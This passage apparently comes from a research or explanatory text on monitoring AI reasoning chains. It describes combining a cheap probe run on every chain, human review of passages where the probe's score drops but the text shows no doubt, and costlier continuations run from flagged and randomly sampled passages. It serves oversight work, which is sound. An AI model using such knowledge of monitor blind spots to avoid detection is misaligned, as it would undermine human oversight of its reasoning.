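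The three methods can also make up for one another's gaps. A developer could run a probe, which takes little compute, on every chain and have people read the passages where its score drops but the text expresses no doubt. The developer could then run continuations, which take more compute, from those passages and from a random sample of the rest. The random sample would catch some of the failures that neither the probe nor the text had flagged.
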